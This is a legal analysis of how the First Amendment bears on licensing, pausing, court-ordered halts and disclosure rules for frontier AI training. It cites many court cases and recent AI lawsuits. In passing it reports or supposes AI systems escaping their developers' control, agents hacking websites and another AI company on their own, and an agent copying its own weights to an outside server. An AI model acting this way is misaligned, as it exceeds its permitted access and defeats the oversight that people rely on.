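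A rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read something to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (Supreme Court, 2022), the city restricted signs that advertised things located elsewhere. An inspector had to read each sign, but the Court considered the rule neutral because it depended on location, whatever the sign's subject. The nerve-agent rule, by contrast, depends on subject. The government might do better with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), where the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The law referred to content, but the Court said it burdened adults only incidentally while the state enforced a valid limit on what children could see. Congress can undoubtedly ban chemical weapons, but extending *Paxton* from children to adults who want to read about chemistry would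 be a large step.

Capabilities that do not depend on a human reader, such as breaking into computers, are easier to regulate. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes capabilities of this kind, such as cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of human control, but it also includes help with weapons, which does depend on a human reader. A court could apply different levels of scrutiny to different parts of the definition. The bill's exception for information already available elsewhere would help the government defend the part about weapons.

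Instructions for crime may also receive less protection than other speech. Paradis himself expects courts to accept laws that stop AI systems from generating directions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The publisher had conceded for purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer would not concede that, so *Rice* supports a law against knowingly helping someone commit a poisoning better than it supports a license requirement for every model that can explain chemistry.

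A court would almost certainly strike down a license requirement or pause that depended on a model's viewpoints. The government could not, for example, refuse a license because a model criticized or defended capitalism. Developers increasingly set a model's values in written documents. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers those documents the most powerful place to influence a model's behavior, but warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. A law requiring models to shut down on command would be more likely to survive, because an agency can test for compliance without examining a model's opinions.

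A rule against speech that the government may otherwise ban can also be unconstitutional if it discriminates by viewpoint. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance used against a teenager who had burned a cross in a Black family's yard. The Minnesota courts had limited the ordinance to "fighting words," which the First Amendment does not protect, but it punished only those that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion. A law against bomb-making instructions would have the same defect if it applied only to models whose output expressed sympathy for a particular cause.

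### The draft-card test

The usual test for a neutral rule that burdens expression comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (Supreme Court, 1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying the cards. The draft system used them to confirm that men had registered and to help them stay in touch with their draft boards. The Court upheld his conviction 7–1, holding that such a law is valid if the government has the constitutional power to enact it, the law furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on speech is no greater than essential. Later decisions, including *Ward*, relaxed the last condition.

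A license for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would meet the first two conditions fairly easily. Congress very likely has the power to require one under the Commerce Clause, and any court would consider preventing mass death an important interest. It is harder to say whether the government's interest is unrelated to expression.

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *O'Brien* test to the conviction of a man who had burned an American flag. Texas wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity, and the Court reasoned that burning a flag threatens that symbol only through the message it sends. A developer could make the same argument if Congress limited compute because large models might teach readers to make a pathogen, since the harm would come from what someone learned by reading the output. The argument would be weaker if Congress acted because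 a large model might attack a power grid or escape its developer's control, as those harms don't depend on anyone reading the output.

A drafter who wants intermediate scrutiny should therefore build the record around harms of that second kind, even if biological weapons worry legislators more. Stray remarks in Congress would matter less than findings in the statute itself. Some of the legislators who voted for the draft-card law in *O'Brien* had plainly wanted to punish protesters, but the Court would not strike down an otherwise valid law because of what a few members said. In *Sorrell*, by contrast, the Court relied on Vermont's formal findings when it concluded that the state was trying to suppress a message.

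### How far courts defer on national security

*TikTok v. Garland* shows how the Supreme Court applies intermediate scrutiny when the government cites a security threat. Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app because China could use it to collect data on about 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The manipulation argument concerns content. The Court relied only on data collection and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A court could likewise uphold an AI law based on the risk of losing control of AI, without deciding whether concerns about weapons instructions are content-based.

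TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on sharing data. The Court said the government did not have to choose them, and it gave weight to officials' judgment that they could not reliably monitor ByteDance's compliance. TikTok also objected that no one had yet shown that China had used the app in this way. The Court said a reasonable inference from substantial evidence was enough, and noted that legislators often have to forecast events without complete proof.

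The Court had been almost as deferential in *Holder*, even though it found that the material-support law regulated speech based on its content. It upheld the law, 6–3, as applied to the plaintiffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a terrorist group could use lessons in negotiation to buy time, and that outside help would free resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. When the government tries to prevent harm in this field, he wrote, it is "not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle." Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government had offered no real evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to terrorism.

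A restriction like this may survive even strict scrutiny. Before the Supreme Court ruled on TikTok, the D.C. Circuit assumed in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024) that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. That ruling matters for frontier AI because, under the FRONTIER Act, challenges to emergency orders would go to the trial court directly below the D.C. Circuit.

Both cases, however, involved foreign adversaries or terrorist groups, and the laws left much speech unrestricted. The *Holder* plaintiffs could still praise the Kurdistan Workers' Party as long as they acted independently of it. ByteDance could have kept TikTok running by selling it. An American developer with secure servers and no foreign owner could argue that a ban on training leaves it no comparable alternative. The government would have a stronger case against that developer with evidence about theft by foreign spies,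 or about models that had already attacked outside systems, than with a general appeal to national security.

### When a rule is a prior restraint

Judges distrust prior restraints because an official who stops speech in advance has to guess at its effects, and the public never sees the speech. The leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (Supreme Court, 1931), concerned a Minneapolis paper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and published many attacks on Jews. A state law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Court struck down the order against the paper, 5–4, but said the government could stop publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

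In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, 6–3, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In a short majority opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and each justice wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Several justices also stressed that Congress had not authorized an order blocking publication.

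A government lawyer who wanted to stop the publication of dangerous AI research would cite *United States v. Progressive* (Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, which concerned historical documents, and pointed out that Congress had authorized this kind of injunction.

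The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the order. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. The case shows that a trial judge will sometimes block publication when the feared harm is severe enough, even if the information adds only modestly to what an adversary knows. But such an order can quickly become useless once someone else finds the same facts. Developers often discover similar training methods independently, so a secrecy order on AI research might not work for long.

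Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which controls "restricted data." This is information about designing or making nuclear weapons, or about producing or using the special nuclear material that fuels weapons and power reactors, unless the government has declassified it. The Act applies even when private citizens work out the information without access to secrets, which is why people call it "born secret." A model that could reliably produce a workable bomb design might raise a question under the Act, though no court has considered whether a model's weights can contain restricted data.

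The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies review patent applications, and the Patent and Trademark Office must order an invention kept secret if an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and thousands are in force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. The act is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because inventors submit their work for this review only when they seek a patent, and a developer can publish model weights without applying for one.

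Congress could write a similar secrecy law for AI research. Mark and Scher think courts would treat it as a "classic" prior restraint and require proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to prove for most machine learning papers, because their danger depends on what other people later build. Nuclear weapons design is also a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while a better training method may improve both medical software and cyberweapons.

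Mark and Scher treat a license to release weights or sell access as a separate kind of prior restraint, which they call "administrative," and expect courts to accept it if its procedures are adequate. The distinction is sound for a training license. An official who reviews a planned run does not forbid any particular message, because the model does not yet exist and nobody knows what it will write. The danger of censorship grows once the model is finished and officials can read its answers. An order that suspended one model because of what it told testers about viruses would look much more like the order against *The Progressive*.

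### What a permit system needs

The rules for permits that depend on content come from film censorship. Maryland required exhibitors to get a state board's approval before showing a movie. Ronald Freedman showed one without seeking approval, which the state conceded the board would have given. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system could delay a film for too long. It held that a censor must either issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed period, that a court must then decide promptly, and that the censor must prove the film unprotected.

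Officials can also abuse a permit system when they have no criteria to follow. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public sidewalks and set any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without applying for a permit, and ruled in its favor, 4–3. The majority reasoned that a newspaper might soften its coverage to please the mayor, and that nobody could prove why he had refused a permit if he did not need a reason. A developer that needs a new license for each model would have a similar reason to avoid criticizing the administration.

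The *Lakewood* rule applies only if a permit is closely connected to expression or to conduct people commonly use for expression. The Court contrasted permits for newspaper racks with building permits, which officials can rarely use for censorship. The government would compare a training run to a construction project. That comparison would be less persuasive if the court had already accepted that the First Amendment covers training, particularly for a law whose threshold applied to little besides language models.

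A content-neutral permit system faces a less demanding test. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), people who wanted to hold rallies for marijuana legalization challenged a rule requiring a permit for events of more than 50 people. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule, which listed 13 grounds for refusal, such as a conflicting booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event, and required officials to explain a denial. The Court held that a content-neutral system needs adequate standards and effective court review, but not all of the *Freedman* safeguards.

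The Supreme Court has not set one maximum period for a decision, but these cases show the range it has considered.

| Decision | Procedure | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) | Chicago's review of films | 50 to 57 days before a court case began | Too long |
| *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) | Customs seizure of allegedly obscene pictures | 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it | Acceptable |
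| *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) | Permits for large park events | 14 days, with an extension to 28 | Acceptable |

The Court has also relaxed the requirement that the government start the lawsuit. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city could leave it to the applicant to sue, because the city was reviewing the business's general fitness and the owner had a strong financial reason to go to court. Frontier developers have an even stronger financial reason. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), the Court accepted ordinary court procedures for a license with neutral criteria, as long as judges decide such cases promptly.

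Congress can follow these rules before courts decide whether they apply to AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the government loses little by answering applications on time and giving reasons, even if courts later decide that weights are not speech. If they decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a licensing system without those protections entirely, perhaps years after companies and officials had come to depend on it. *Bernstein* shows the risk, since the Ninth Circuit panel objected to the encryption license's procedures without denying that the government had a serious interest in controlling encryption.

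The main argument against Vagle's approach is that deadlines can force an agency to approve a model it does not understand. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency pause the deadline while a developer withholds test results. But an agency that could keep asking for more information would have no real deadline, so a single extension of fixed length would be safer.

### A 90-day review, with and without limits

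Suppose Congress requires an agency to review every training run above 10²⁶ operations. To get a license, a developer must submit its plans for securing the weights, containing the model during tests and stopping the run if something goes wrong. The agency has 90 days to decide, and the license is granted automatically if it misses the deadline. It can refuse only by finding in writing that the plans fail published standards. A rejected developer can go straight to a federal court, which must hear the case quickly and require the agency to justify its decision.

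The agency's criteria do not include what the model may discuss, so *Thomas* is the closest comparison. The standards limit officials' discretion, and the developer gets effective court review. Under *O'Brien*, the rule serves an important interest in preventing theft and loss of control, and it leaves developers free to publish research, train smaller models and sell the models they already have.

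The developer's best argument would be that the 90-day limit is too long. It is more than three times the longest period in *Thomas*, and about three times the 29 days that a cluster of 100,000 chips might take to reach the threshold. But a rally can lose its purpose if it misses an election or an anniversary, and reviewing a rally permit does not require inspecting a data center. A developer usually plans a large run for months and could apply while it was still assembling chips. If the agency could show that a competent security review takes about 90 days, a court would probably uphold the rule. The rule would be more likely to be upheld if it set a 30-day limit for developers whose facilities the agency had recently inspected.

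The result could change if the agency also asked whether the model might produce instructions for culturing a dangerous virus. The review would then depend partly on the content of the model's output, and a court might require the full *Freedman* safeguards. Under *Teitel*, 90 days would seem much too long, although judges might allow more time for a chemical or biological threat than for a film.

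If Congress removed the deadline and the criteria, so that nobody could train above the threshold until the agency approved, a court would probably strike down the rule on its face. Officials could leave an application unanswered because they disliked the company's politics, and a court would have no standard for telling that reason from a legitimate one. A strong government interest would not save the law, because the defect is the officials' unlimited discretion. In *Lakewood* the Court refused to assume that a mayor would act in good faith and follow limits that the ordinance did not contain.

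The agency could still repair the second version before a court struck it down. Under *Lakewood*, the limits can come from a binding administrative interpretation or a well-established practice, as well as from the text of the law. A regulation that bound the agency to a 90-day deadline and to published security standards might be enough, but a press release promising to act quickly would not.

### A full pause

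A pause gives officials no discretion over individual applications, so *Lakewood* and *Freedman* would pose little obstacle. It is more vulnerable to the objection that it is poorly tailored, because it would also stop harmless training runs.

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was neutral and protected access to the clinics, but the state had not shown that it had seriously tried milder measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. A developer challenging a pause would ask why Congress had not first tried licensing, outside testing or better security. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student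 intends to use it for one.

Congress might answer that those measures work only when someone can recognize a dangerous model in time. If nobody has a reliable test for whether a more capable model will escape control, regulators issuing licenses would have to either approve models without good evidence or refuse them all. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a Wisconsin town's complete ban on picketing targeted at a particular home, reasoning that a complete ban can be narrow if everything it covers is "an appropriately targeted evil." The government would have to persuade a court that every training run above the threshold carries the same unmeasurable risk. That claim is more plausible for a threshold set just above the largest existing models than for one that would cover models companies have used safely for years.

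A time limit would also help a pause survive judicial review. A one-year pause while an agency develops tests has a purpose that a court can check, and Congress would have to produce new evidence to renew it. Sen. Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to defend as a temporary response to ignorance. It might cover fewer models, however, depending on how the law defined superintelligence.

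The more basic objection is that the worst harm is only predicted. No AI system has killed thousands of people, and a developer would argue that the government cannot restrict speech based on a prediction. The strength of this argument depends on the level of scrutiny. In *Brown*, the video game case, California had studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, found no proof that the games caused harm, and held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty. The Court distinguished *Turner*, the cable case, because it applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under that standard, the government needs substantial evidence that the danger is real, but it can draw reasonable predictions from that evidence.

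Supporters of a pause often argue that even a small chance of an enormous disaster justifies strong precautions. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is, on average, as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. The Supreme Court once used a version of this reasoning in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of 11 Communist Party leaders. A plurality weighed the gravity of a possible revolution, "discounted by its improbability," against the harm to free speech. Under this approach, a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction, however weak the evidence for it. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) later held that the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. But that test was written for people who urge others to break the law, and it fits poorly with a machine that might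 cause harm without persuading anyone.

The government could cite past incidents as well as forecasts. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that AI agents had hacked government websites and companies, including a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The hacking incidents are better evidence than his estimate because they show that developers have already lost control of systems in ways that harmed outsiders. But they most directly support rules on testing and containment. To justify a pause, the government would need evidence that such rules cannot keep up as models become more capable.

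A short, content-neutral pause on the largest training runs would have a reasonable chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny if the government had a good evidentiary record. It would probably fail strict scrutiny unless the government could show why a license would not work.

### Halts ordered by a court

Some opponents of frontier development are asking judges to stop it without waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices, and also allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic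 Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best system it had when they filed their complaint. The order would also stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. In effect, a judge would impose a pause on five developers, with no compute threshold and no end date.

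To sue under this California law, the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, as the law requires of private plaintiffs. Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

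The First Amendment applies even though private groups brought the case, because a judge's order is government action. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a Chicago real estate broker had persuaded an Illinois court to stop a neighborhood group from handing out leaflets that criticized him. The Supreme Court threw out the order as an unjustified prior restraint. Calling the companies' conduct a nuisance would not avoid the problem, since Minnesota had used a nuisance law in *Near*. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a Texas nuisance procedure that let judges bar a theater from showing unnamed films in the future because it had shown obscene ones. The developers could argue that the nonprofits similarly want to ban models no one has yet seen.

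Some orders that burden speech are not prior restraints. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (Supreme Court, 1994), a Florida judge had restricted protests outside an abortion clinic after protesters violated an earlier order. The Court held that the restrictions were not a prior restraint, because the judge had imposed them for past unlawful conduct and the protesters could still express their views elsewhere. It still examined the order more closely than it would a neutral statute, because a judge can aim an injunction at particular people. Under the Court's test, an injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant interest. The Court upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway but struck down a ban on approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic without their consent.

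The proposed order's limits on training would probably come under *Madsen*, because they depend on a system's capability, not its message. A ban on deployment is closer to a prior restraint, since it would keep users from reading anything a new model wrote. Both parts would have trouble meeting the requirement to burden no more speech than necessary. The plaintiffs object to five practices, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A judge could forbid those practices directly, whereas an order against every more capable system would also stop a company from releasing a safer one. The broader order would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would have to decide whether a new model that is better at mathematics but worse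 at writing is more capable.

Florida has asked for a narrower order. The state sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney general later asked the court to block the company from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion was still pending in mid-November, Claims Journal reported. This request would be easier to defend under *Madsen*, because OpenAI could keep working if it accepted oversight. But the order would work something like a license for one company, so the judge would need to specify who approves OpenAI's safeguards, by what standards and how quickly.

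After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. A company's own decision to stop does not violate the First Amendment, but Florida can cite the pause as evidence that the danger is serious and that stopping is practical. OpenAI can answer that no order is necessary while training is paused.

If a judge ordered a halt, the developers would be entitled to a fast appeal. In *National Socialist Party of America v. Village of Skokie* (1977), Illinois courts had barred a Nazi group from marching in a Chicago suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived, and had refused to suspend the order during the appeal. The Supreme Court held that a state that imposes such a restraint on speech must provide immediate appellate review or allow the speech in the meantime. A California appeals court that treated the halt as a restraint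 on speech would have to rule quickly or suspend it, even if the nonprofits warned that a model trained during the appeal could never be contained.

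## Testing, disclosure and inspection as license conditions

A developer that accepts the need for a license can still challenge what the license requires. Congress might make a licensee publish a safety plan, send test results to the Commerce Department, retrain a model that fails a test, and let federal evaluators inspect its offices and computers. The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say, and the Fourth Amendment limits searches of its premises and files. A court could strike down one of these conditions and leave the rest of the license in force.

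### When the government makes a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The right also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that strict scrutiny is the default for laws that compel speech because they dictate its content.

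Courts are more lenient toward rules that restrict commercial speech, which includes advertising and some other statements about products for sale. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity, because the ban also covered advertisements for energy-saving devices. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

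The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (Supreme Court, 1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to disclose this. It reasoned that a company has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services, so a rule requiring its disclosure need only be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

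*NIFLA v. Becerra* (Supreme Court, 2018) made *Zauderer* harder for governments to use. California required certain licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 for the clinics because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The majority said it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the decision put ordinary consumer and securities rules in doubt, because nearly every disclosure law requires particular content.

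Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's notice about cell phone radiation, but according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. By that reasoning, a law requiring a developer to warn the public that its model could help kill thousands of people would be vulnerable to challenge. A requirement to publish the model's score on a named test would be much safer, because people can agree on the score even if they disagree about what it means.

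In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that the state could still require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. A license that required a developer to explain how its model handles racism or misinformation would be open to the same objection.

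Challenges to federal licensing rules would often reach the D.C. Circuit, whose precedents could support either side. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), the court applied *Zauderer* to country-of-origin labels on meat, although nobody had deceived shoppers. A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, it refused to apply *Zauderer* outside advertising and product labels. A developer could cite the second case to challenge a requirement to post safety reports on its website.

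### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most advanced lawsuit over compelled disclosure by AI developers challenges California's AB 2013, passed in 2024. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

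xAI sued in the federal court for the Central District of California on December 29, 2025, more than three months before its Colorado lawsuit. The next day it posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. xAI argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague to follow, and that publication would take its trade secrets without payment. Its complaint called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports.

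Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in *X.AI v. Bonta* on March 4, 2026. He first found that xAI had standing, because it had made clear that it did not want to disclose anything more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and Bernal accepted that facts about datasets could qualify. But xAI described the industry in general terms, conceding that many companies' datasets overlap. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Hattingh had foreseen this difficulty in January, writing that a company with a novel method of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. xAI could still try again with specifics,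 since courts let parties file trade secrets under seal.

xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal started from strict scrutiny because AB 2013 requires companies to speak directly to the public, but he concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what models say, and quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated outputs. He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

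Under that test, he thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But evidence might later show that they were of little use or that the state had demanded too much. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood that an injunction requires, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found the vagueness claim weaker, noting that xAI had easily used "dataset," a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

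On appeal, xAI argues that Judge Bernal excused California from proving its case. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company says that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest the state had asserted and that the judge speculated the state might find a better one later. This is xAI's best point, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that a party with the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the injunction stage, and *Central Hudson* places that burden on the government. California answers that the summaries let people compare systems and trace their biases and limitations. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state and wants a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about products.

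The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the duty to publish remained in effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the judges apply strict scrutiny. A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, because legislators could respond with exemptions and definitions.

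### Reports to the public and reports to a regulator

A licensing agency needs information more than the public does, and courts seem readier to let the government require reports to an agency than disclosures to the public. Oregon requires drug companies to tell a state agency their costs, their profits and their reasons when the price of an expensive drug rises by at least 10 percent in a year. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were commercial speech and that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. According to partoftheappeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the court rejected a presumption of strict scrutiny for reports to the government and reserved that test for reports that require a political or ideological statement. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought that making a company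 explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

Oregon's agency posts most of what it receives, so the ruling in *Stolfi* does not depend on keeping the reports confidential. A developer that reports its compute, security measures and test scores in confidence would have an even weaker objection, and confidentiality also weakens the claim that the government has destroyed a trade secret. But it also keeps information from the public. Oregon may publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, drug companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims, and the agency had not overridden any of them.

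Keeping reports confidential does not always make a reporting requirement constitutional. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the lists private but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to give those assessments to the attorney general only on request, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law made them offer opinions about what was harmful.

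*NetChoice* matters for AI because many safety proposals require developers to assess the risks of their own models. A developer could argue that a written assessment of whether its model endangers society is an opinion too. The government would answer that *NetChoice* concerned judgments about other people's speech, while an estimate of whether a model can break into a power grid is an engineering judgment, like a manufacturer's report on a faulty brake. That answer is persuasive for cyberattacks and loss of control, but less so for a duty to assess "misinformation." An agency can reduce the legal risk by asking for test data and drawing its own conclusions.

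The Supreme Court may revise these rules. On June 22, 2026, it asked the Justice Department whether to hear the drug companies' appeal from *Stolfi*. The Court makes such requests in only about a dozen cases each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

### Testing a model and changing it

A drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, and the fact that the trials end in a written report does not excuse it. A test of whether an AI agent can escape a sealed computer or steal a password looks much the same. The comparison is harder to make when testers have to read what the model writes, for example to learn whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. A developer could say that the government is making it submit speech for official review, as Maryland's film board did to exhibitors in *Freedman*.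 But the test alone suppresses nothing, and the answers can stay with the testers, so the serious First Amendment question is what the agency may do with a bad result.

If the agency withholds a license until the developer stops its agent from copying its own weights to an outside server, it is requiring a safety repair, much like a new brake. If it demands that the model refuse to give instructions for culturing a virus, it is restricting output by subject and must defend the restriction like any other rule about dangerous instructions. If it demands "balanced" answers about immigration, it will almost certainly lose in court. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, and in *Moody* it said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological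 balance."

Some required additions to a model's output should survive a First Amendment challenge. For example, requiring a chatbot to tell users it is a machine compels disclosure of a fact about the product that hardly anyone disputes, which is close to what *Zauderer* allows.

The form of the requirement also affects its First Amendment risk. An agency could cap the rate at which a model fails a security test and let the developer decide whether to filter its data, train the model to refuse or screen its answers. If the agency dictated the model's values or its example answers, it would face the argument from *303 Creative*.

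Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content. The federal district court refused a preliminary injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Because the ruling rested on delay, it offers little guidance on whether a state can regulate a model's output as a product defect.

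### Government evaluators inside the company

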